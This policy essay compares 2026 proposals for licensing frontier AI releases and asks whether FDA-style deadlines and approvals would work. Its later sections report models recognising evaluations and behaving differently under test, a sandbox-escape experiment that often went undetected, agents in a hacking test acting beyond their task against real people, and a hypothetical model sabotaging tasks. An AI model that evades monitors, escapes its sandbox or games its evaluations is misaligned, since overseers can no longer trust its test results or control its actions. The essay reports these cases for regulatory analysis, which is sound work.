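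Next, on June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available "as fast as we can". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives this chronology.

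OpenAI waited 12 days between the limited preview and the clearance, which is quick by the standards of any regulator described so far. But the order sets no time limit for that stage, so OpenAI could not have known in advance how long it would wait. A lawsuit would have been little use, because a request is not a decision that a court can cancel, and OpenAI had agreed to it.

Anthropic faced a binding measure, but it too would have had trouble challenging it in court. The Commerce Department normally acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts the department's decisions under the Act from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

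The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, about when the order required it. It did not publish the document, and several senators wrote to ask what was in it. The framework may include a time limit for the stage in which OpenAI waited, or a rule for what happens when that limit passes, but only the government and perhaps the companies would know.

### Licensing without a licence?

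The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to an unwritten licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It says the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, without explicit authority from Congress. The export controls on Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they refused a request.

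The think tank worries most about abuse. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was in court defending its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". With no published rules, officials could treat one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor released its own. The Interior Department left wind farms waiting for a signature, so this kind of favouritism is a realistic concern.

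The closest the administration has come to an answer is the disclaimer in the June order, which came before the export controls and OpenAI's limited preview. Trump has since said that AI companies should police themselves. Neither the disclaimer nor Trump's statement explains why OpenAI needed approval.

The charge is largely right as a description of June and July. A company held back a finished product because officials asked, and launched it broadly once they agreed. But the evidence comes from two companies over less than four weeks, and it doesn't show that the government would have punished OpenAI for refusing. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to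 the courts and possibly a congressional override.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord deals with frontier models in general and is unrelated to the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

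Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
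4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

All four layers answer to the company. The government receives no application and makes no decision, so a deadline would have nothing to apply to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

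The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord may still be useful, because if outside auditors spend a year inside these companies, a later regulator will have people who know how to do the job. For now, though, an auditor who finds a dangerous fault can only report it to the board.

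### Who could block a release?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would have up to 30 days to review a model. The funding resembles the FDA's user fees and carries the same risk if the companies that pay also help set the time limits.

A 30-day limit amounts to default approval if a company may release its model when the reviewing body misses the deadline. If the company has to keep waiting, the limit is only a target, like the EPA's 90 days for new chemicals.

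Other proposals differ on whether the reviewer can block a release. OpenAI's plan, published in June, gives its evaluator no such power, while Anthropic's, published eight days later, gives it to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the central difference between the two plans. It also warns that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

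In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration tests before they carry passengers. He wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

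The company's detailed version is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. They would publish test results when they release a model and a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review the risk report, and a government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

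- The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

Under Anthropic's framework, a company could apparently release a model while the agency was still reviewing it, whereas an airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator certifies it. The agency would have to catch any problems after release. It could then ban the company from releasing further models until the company corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The framework sets no deadline for the agency's review.

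The framework also includes several optional limits on the agency. One would let it act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would give much of the agency's power to the evaluator. If the evaluator made an honest mistake and reported no serious risk, the agency could do nothing, even if its own scientists disagreed. Anthropic recognizes that companies may shop around for a lenient evaluator and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

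Another option would require the agency to sue before imposing any penalty or ban. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but its measure would end "after a set period" unless a court upheld it. Anthropic does not specify how long that period would be. If the court had not ruled by then, the model would return to the market, just as it would if the agency lost. Companies could also challenge a penalty in a fast-track court review.

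The public could read redacted versions of the reports, and civil society groups could comment each year on which developers the rules should cover. Amodei adds that governments may need much stricter rules if AI comes to resemble nuclear weapons material more than it resembles aircraft.

### A compulsory wait between models

Five months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The proposal would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own wait of 14 days.

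This waiting period sets a minimum time before a company can go ahead, whereas a time limit usually sets the longest an authority may take. As in merger review, the company can proceed when the period ends unless somebody has used another power to stop it, so the period's usefulness depends on the work officials and evaluators do in the meantime.

Even without a reviewer, the wait would limit how fast AI could speed up its own development. If each new model were much stronger than the last and had to go unused for 90 days, a company could take at most about four steps a year, however little time the training took. A 60-day wait would allow six steps, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The limit would hardly matter to a company that needed a year to train each model, but it would matter a lot if AI cut that time to a few weeks.

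A company could weaken the rule by releasing many slightly stronger models, none "much stronger" than the one before. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.

Amodei still opposes a general pause. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture".

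### Emergency orders that lapse

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has the most exact time limits of any American proposal discussed here. A developer would only have to publish a report on a new model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk, no later than the model's release, and would not need approval to release it.

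The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed outside assessor. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of both. The break-even calculation for medicines and chemicals uses the same reasoning.

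An assessor who found the precautions inadequate could not stop a release. The company would have 14 days to describe its planned response, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether it was adequate. The bill would fine a company for failing to report but not for reporting honestly and proceeding anyway, although the Commerce Department might be able to require corrections through its own rules.

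If the danger were imminent, the assessor would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The process would run as follows:

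1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and rule.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the ruling if that comes sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days.
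5. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that date.

Suppose the company asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary rules on day 40, the last day allowed. The department then has five days to issue a final order. If the ruling comes on day 46, the provisional order has already lapsed, and the Secretary can't issue a final order without one in effect. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order only if the facts have materially changed. Missing a renewal date by one day would have the same result.

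This is a form of default approval, and it applies to the models that officials consider most dangerous. A company would benefit if its hearing ran late, so its lawyers would have reason to complicate the case. Congress could keep the deadlines and fix this problem by letting the Secretary issue a second order on the same facts when a hearing ran late.

The 90-day limit is better justified, because a temporary ban can easily become permanent when nobody has to defend it. The bill would make the Secretary defend a ban about four times a year. The Secretary would also have to lift an order early once the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a company's request to do so.

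Until a final order replaced a provisional one, the company could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. After that, only the federal district court in Washington could hear the case. The judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days, and the model would stay suspended unless the judge ordered otherwise. The bill directs judges to act quickly but sets no deadline for a ruling, so a 90-day order could expire before a court decided whether it was lawful.

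Nobody outside the government could force the Secretary to act. Members of the public could report dangerous incidents, but officials would have to read only the reports from companies. The public could read final orders with secrets removed. Someone injured by a model could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

The bill would also make this process the only way for the government, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any restriction imposed for that reason by other means. This rule would cover export controls like those of June 12 if officials justified them by such a risk. It might also cover a request like the one to OpenAI, since it applies to any action whose "purpose or effect" is to limit a release. But an administration could avoid the rule by giving another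 reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

Another gap is that the assessments might never begin. The duty to hire an assessor starts a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one with room for a client. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill attaches no consequence to missing that deadline. Meanwhile, states could not impose new obligations on developers in the same areas, apparently from the day the bill became law. A hammer like those of 1984 would help, for example by letting states keep their powers until the first assessor had a licence.

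### A pause with no end date

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives in Congress, want the opposite default. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and released it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency was "up and running" and had established clear rules and processes for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval before releasing an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

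The summary sets no date for the agency to open or finish its rules, so the pause could continue indefinitely. As with the 1984 hammers, the affected companies would all press the government to finish, but those bans began only after the EPA had missed its deadline, while this pause would not wait for a missed deadline. A president could try to stop AI by leaving the agency without a head, or speed it up by approving a page of weak rules within weeks.

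The summary also doesn't give a deadline for reviewing each model or explain what would happen if the agency were late. Since a company would need approval, a late review would presumably keep the model off the market, as happens with medicines.

The permanent ban is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, which names conditions for lifting a prohibition. Sanders and Casar name none, so a future Congress would have to repeal the law to lift it. Their definition is also much broader, covering AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that this would criminalize today's AI. The literal wording could well cover some current models, which the agency could then never approve, however good its rules were.

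Sanders said people in America and around the world "must determine that future" in his office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The announcement mentions no public vote or hearing. The bill would give the agency an advisory board of AI experts, so the public would take part only by electing the Congress that passed the law. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

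### How the schemes compare

The point these schemes most often leave open is what happens when a time limit expires. The June order doesn't specify it, and no published rule covered OpenAI's wait for clearance. Anthropic's framework specifies what happens when a provisional ban expires, but not when it would expire. The Sanders-Casar summary ties the end of the pause to an event with no date. Only the FRONTIER Act specifies both a date and what happens then, which is that the company may resume.

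The table compares the government's practice and the accord with Anthropic's framework and the two bills.

| Scheme | Time limit | If time runs out | Who decides | Access to courts | Role of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days of access | Unstated, but release remains legal | The company | No decision to challenge | None, and the test is classified |
| Export controls and GPT-5.6 clearance | None published | Unstated | Commerce Department and White House | Very limited | None |
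| White House accord | None | Nothing expires | Company boards | No legal duty to enforce | None |
| Anthropic's framework | None for reviews; "a set period" for provisional bans | Model stays available; provisional ban ends | An agency, or a court at its request | Fast-track review for companies | Can read reports and comment on coverage |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Order lapses and the company may resume | Secretary of Commerce | One court, after a final order | Can report incidents and read redacted orders |
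| Sanders-Casar bill | None in the summary | Pause continues | A new federal agency | Not covered in the summary | No vote; experts advise the agency |

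## Would the devices work for a decision on advanced AI?

Several of these schemes would make AI companies wait for an official decision before releasing a model, much as drug makers wait for the FDA. Daniel Carpenter, who studied the drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines, has since looked at whether the agency's methods suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, with each power strengthening the other. Drug makers run careful trials because they can't sell anything without approval, and they try to keep the regulator's trust because they will soon submit another drug.

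### Why AI is harder to license than medicine

A regulator has to know what it is approving. A medicine is a particular molecule, and the FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients who took the same one. An AI model can behave differently once someone, often a customer rather than the developer, trains it further or connects it to new software. A regulator could also count a single release as one product or two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards.

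Carpenter and Ezell worry more about the tests. Drug reviewers know from long experience to look for liver damage, and trials measure how often a drug causes it. AI reviewers may be able to list the possible disasters but not estimate the probability of any of them, a problem known as Knightian uncertainty. The list may also omit the worst danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officials ran stress tests that did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. AI testers who act as attackers have the same difficulty, because they can try only the attacks they have thought of.

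An AI model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it, whereas a failed medicine left on the shelf harms nobody. Thieves could copy the model, its developer could use it internally, and even testing it can be dangerous. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, describes a test of hacking ability in which AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for such cases. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs or for running large data centres.

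Enforcement is also harder for AI. Doctors and insurers help keep unapproved medicines out of use, but few groups play that role for AI. A company could train a model in secret or move abroad. Frontier training currently needs so many chips that outsiders could probably notice it, but methods that need fewer chips may change that. Oversight has gaps even for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study the drugs further.

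They don't conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with a power to remove bad products from sale, and the power to block drugs before sale came decades later, when pharmacology had advanced. Lighter rules for AI could likewise help officials work out definitions and tests. California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish how they manage risks, is one attempt at such rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), presents it as a response to the dilemma that acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed.

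Legislatures can learn from experience when dangers start small. Congress strengthened drug law after a toxic medicine in 1937 and again after thalidomide, and the country survived both. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the most severe AI risks may create conditions "from which it is hard to escape", so a legislature worried about those risks has to act before the first disaster.

### Is 60 days long enough?

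Hassabis proposed a review of up to 30 days, and Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Thirty days is enough to answer some questions, because testers can run many copies of a model at once. To be 95% confident that a model fails dangerously in fewer than one task in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tasks without a dangerous failure. If each task takes a day, 1,000 copies could finish in 30 days.

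But a 60-day review will miss a fault that appears only after a model has worked on one project for three months, however many copies the testers run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a minimum test period before a developer may use a new model even internally. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents.

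More time doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) also reports the figure. If suspicion makes a model behave better, even 30,000 tests give a precise but overly favorable estimate of how it behaves in ordinary use. Carpenter and Grimmer's regulator learned from every extra month of evidence only because that evidence was unbiased.

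The 96% doesn't prove that models fool their testers, since tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that all six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did, and a correct purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

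Anthropic's audits suggest that models' awareness of being tested affects what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audits linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. A regulator relying on such tests would face an error of unknown size and direction. Comparing tests with real use would help, but that is possible only once at least some customers have the model.

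Evaluators can often show within 60 days that a model is dangerous, because they need to make it do something dangerous only once, but they can't yet show that a model is safe. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They would have a regulator certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of certifying a model at one moment.

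Monitoring is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. 凤凰网科技 reports that with the weakest protections, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards switched off, so these figures don't describe the product customers use.

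New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and Fable 5.1 on September 1, 84 days later. Version 5.2 followed within 71 days, since Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed it on November 11 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If five leading companies each released a model every 77 days, a regulator would get about 24 applications a year. If each review took 100 days, six or seven would be open at any time, and companies would often finish the next model before they got an answer about the last. That caseload is small compared with that of the EPA's chemicals office, but each case is far harder.

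### What should happen when time runs out?

OpenAI's June plan would require a government evaluation before a company released one of the most capable models. If the evaluator ran out of time because it lacked staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a rule is weakest when the evaluator is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

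The break-even rule for medicines and chemicals compares the cost of waiting with the harm that further review would prevent. If one new AI model would raise world output, roughly $120 trillion a year, by 1%, which is a generous assumption, a three-month wait would cost $0.3 trillion. The calculation also counts each death as a loss of $10 million, close to the figure US regulators use, and assumes that further review would catch half of all dangerous models.

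| Deaths if the model is dangerous | Loss | Default approval is better only if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 5.7%, or 1 in 18 |
| 100 million | $1,000 trillion | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700 |
| 8 billion, or everyone alive | $80,000 trillion | 0.00075%, or 1 in 130,000 |

Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction. That estimate covers AI as a whole. Spread evenly over 200 releases, it comes to about 0.05% for each, which is still 70 times the limit in the last row. On these numbers, failure to decide by the deadline should count as refusal.

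The conclusion depends partly on how good the tests are. At a risk of 0.05%, a three-month wait is worthwhile only if further review catches more than about one in 140 of the models that would cause extinction. A test that every dangerous model detected and passed would fall short of even this low rate, because it would catch none. Bad tests therefore both weaken the case for waiting and make approvals less reliable.

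All of this rests on guesses, including the 10%, which is an opinion rather than a measurement. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest rule just because a world-ending catastrophe is imaginable. Waiting could also increase the danger if it let a less careful developer take the lead. Default approval might still suit minor updates to a model the regulator has already approved, as it suits small changes to an existing antenna tower, provided officials can tell which updates are minor.

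### One decider, several testers

A single authority would make good use of scarce experts. Most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects a government evaluator to have trouble matching those companies' pay. A draft House bill implied a budget of around $100 million a year. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could test the models itself instead of creating an industry of private assessors.

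Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every company's models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Such a body could also abuse its power. The Cato Institute complains that after the government's interventions in the summer of 2026, nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the informal process worse in some ways, because a system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

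Dividing the work reduces both dangers. Nguyen and colleagues would separate the people who define "safe" from those who build testing tools and those who evaluate models, and would bar AI companies from funding the definitions. Several independent teams could then test a model while one authority decided. This keeps a single veto and makes it more likely that somebody notices a flaw. It helps much less if the model can detect every team's tests.

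### Who could sue, and with what evidence?

A company could sue over a refusal, because it would lose money. People who think an approved model is dangerous would find it harder to sue. US federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a concrete injury or soon will. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government would intercept their calls could not sue, because the harm was not "certainly impending". Someone who fears that a model will help to cause a pandemic would probably fail for the same reason.

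If only companies can sue, courts will correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, and officials who dislike losing in court will lean towards approval. Congress can't simply waive the constitutional limits on who can sue, but those limits apply only to federal courts, so it could let outsiders take their objections to an independent panel within the government.

Judges reviewing a complaint can check whether the agency followed its published criteria and answered the company's evidence, but they can't easily decide whether a model that sabotages 2% of its tasks is too dangerous to release.

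Much of the evidence would be secret, because a detailed account of how a model attacks power stations would help attackers. But secrecy can also hide a weak case. According to the Cato Institute, the government justified its export controls on Anthropic's models with "verbal evidence" and no report of an expert evaluation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration did not publish the testing framework it completed in August. Without seeing the framework, a company can't show that officials broke its rules.

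Courts have handled secret evidence before. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. In some British cases, a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. For AI, Nguyen and colleagues suggest fixing three levels of disclosure in advance: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of what the model can do. A judge would need access to all three.

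### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below is an illustration, not an existing proposal, and its numbers are only examples. It would work as follows for each new system:

1. The company submits the model, its safeguards and its test results. The agency has 10 days to ask for anything missing from a published list. If it doesn't ask, the application counts as complete.
2. The agency has 60 days to approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse it, and must give reasons.
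3. The agency may take one extension of 30 days if it states which question is still open.
4. If the agency still hasn't decided, the application counts as refused and goes automatically to a higher panel, which has 30 days to decide. If the panel is late too, the refusal stands.
5. The company has 30 days to sue over the result, and outsiders have 30 days to object to an approval before the panel. Until then, the developer may not publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy, because nobody can recall them.

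A company that filed a complete application would have an answer within 100 days, or 130 if the agency failed to decide.

Lifting a prohibition on superintelligence would not begin with an application, so a calendar date would start the process. Every two years, by March 1, a panel of 20 scientists would have to publish a finding on whether anyone could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. If at least 15 said yes, the legislature would have to vote by September 1 on whether to lift the ban, with no amendments allowed. Any member could force the vote, as a senator did over Yucca Mountain. The ban would stay unless a majority voted to lift it.

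### Three cases

Deadlines hardly matter when the evidence is clear. If, on day 25, testers get a model to design a working attack on a power grid despite its safeguards, the agency refuses the application on day 40. The company can then fix the fault and apply again. A modest upgrade that passes every test might win approval just as quickly. On the prohibition, the legislature might vote no even if 18 of the 20 scientists say yes, because people can reject a technology that experts consider safe.

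**Disputed evidence.** One team finds that a model sabotages 2% of ordinary office tasks. Another finds no sabotage and suspects that the model misunderstood the first team's test. The agency takes its extension on day 70 and must choose by day 100, though more testing may not settle the question. If the feared harm is limited, it could approve the model for 500 closely monitored customers and require a new application after 90 days, when there would be evidence from real use. If the feared harm is catastrophic, it should refuse. On the prohibition, 12 scientists say yes and eight say no. The majority will complain, but this falls short of the threshold everyone knew beforehand, so there is no vote for at least two years.

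**An agency that stays silent.** After its August incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests to improve security, and it could not resume most of its evaluation work until around October 1. A 60-day limit could have run out during the pause. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could then have released its model just after the evaluator discovered that its own tests were unsafe. Under the illustrative procedure, the application would count as refused on day 100, and the panel could send the model to another evaluator. If the panel also missed its deadline, a court could order it to decide but could not order it to approve the application.

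The devices would be weakest against a government that wants to block AI and leaves the agency's posts empty. All the leading companies would then be stuck at once and would complain together, but that pressure wouldn't help if officials were blocking only one company they disliked. For the prohibition, the scientists are more likely to be the ones who fail to give an answer. A law can replace panel members who don't publish a finding, but it can't ensure that the panel knows the answer.

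### Objections from opponents of pre-approval

The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that cautious regulation causes deaths. The FDA approved propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Holding back a general-purpose AI model could do more harm, because the same model might read medical scans, help find new drugs and detect flaws in software. The essay also notes that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months.

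A wait of 100 days is about a tenth of propranolol's first delay. If every model arrives 100 days late, users stay 100 days behind rather than falling further behind with each model. That would still be a permanent loss, and some patients would die because of it. Early access for hospitals and security teams would reduce the harm, and the essay accepts such access for people who defend computer systems. Not all developers still think that maximum speed is responsible. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

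The essay's complaint that approval favours big companies is harder to answer. Large firms can pay lawyers and survive delays, while start-ups and university laboratories often can't. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend on having a small number of large firms, because officials can keep track of them. A regulator might therefore prefer a concentrated industry. Exempting small developers and charging fees in proportion to revenue would help, but a growing start-up would still have to pay the full cost once it reached the frontier. Developers who publish their weights face a further problem, because they can't control what others do to an approved model.

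Opponents could also object that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech is unconstitutional because it amounts to censorship in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must, within a short, fixed time, either license a film or go to court to justify stopping it. If judges treated releasing an AI model like showing a film, a rule that treats a missed deadline as a refusal would probably be unconstitutional. The agency would have to sue whenever it wanted to stop a release, as it would under one option in Anthropic's framework. Courts have not settled whether the comparison between models and films holds.

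### Objections from supporters of a prohibition

People who want superintelligence banned may see any timetable as pressure to approve. The FDA's approvals did bunch just before its deadlines. If a model is automatically refused when the deadline passes, officials have one less reason to approve it just beforehand, since those who are unsure can let the time run out. Some might still approve a model to avoid having a higher panel take over the case.

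Repeated votes on lifting the ban create a subtler pressure toward lifting it, because a no lasts only until the next vote, while a single yes may be irreversible. If each vote had an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance of at least one yes in five votes would be 67%. Requiring a yes in two consecutive votes would cut the chance of lifting the ban to 13%. Sweden similarly requires two decisions by parliament, with an election in between, to change its constitution. Real votes are not independent, because opinions change slowly, but repeated votes still favor lifting the ban.

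Others object that a lasting no may be the right answer. Scher and colleagues expect that solving the safety problems could take decades. The illustrative procedure allows for this, because the legislature votes only after a positive finding. If the findings stayed negative for 30 years, the legislature would never vote, and scientists would have given their reasons 15 times. Anyone who thinks that no evidence could justify superintelligence will reject even this procedure. That position is consistent, but it supports a permanent ban rather than one that could be lifted with scientific consensus and public agreement.

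### Rivals abroad

Both sides worry about countries that don't follow the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China that wasn't enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want a worldwide agreement with inspections that would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

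How much of its lead a company loses to licensing depends on what it may do while it waits. If it can't use its new model at all, a 100-day review takes up more than half of a six-month lead. If the rule covers only public release, the company can use the model internally to build the next one and loses little of its lead, but nobody outside has checked the model during the period when theft or misbehaviour inside the company could do the most harm. annawang's initial 10-day wait before internal use would take up about 5% of the lead and would catch only the problems that appear quickly.

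Stricter rules don't always drive an industry abroad. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States and later tightened its rules instead of using lax ones to attract companies. But a foreign medicine needs approval from the importing country's regulator before doctors can prescribe it, while anyone can download a model whose weights are public.

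A prohibition is even more vulnerable, because any country able to build superintelligence could end it for everyone. The arithmetic that works against a project needing many approvals would here work against the ban. If ten countries had that ability and each had an independent 95% chance of keeping to the ban for a decade, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 60%. A better procedure in Washington would not change the other nine countries' odds, though inspections might.
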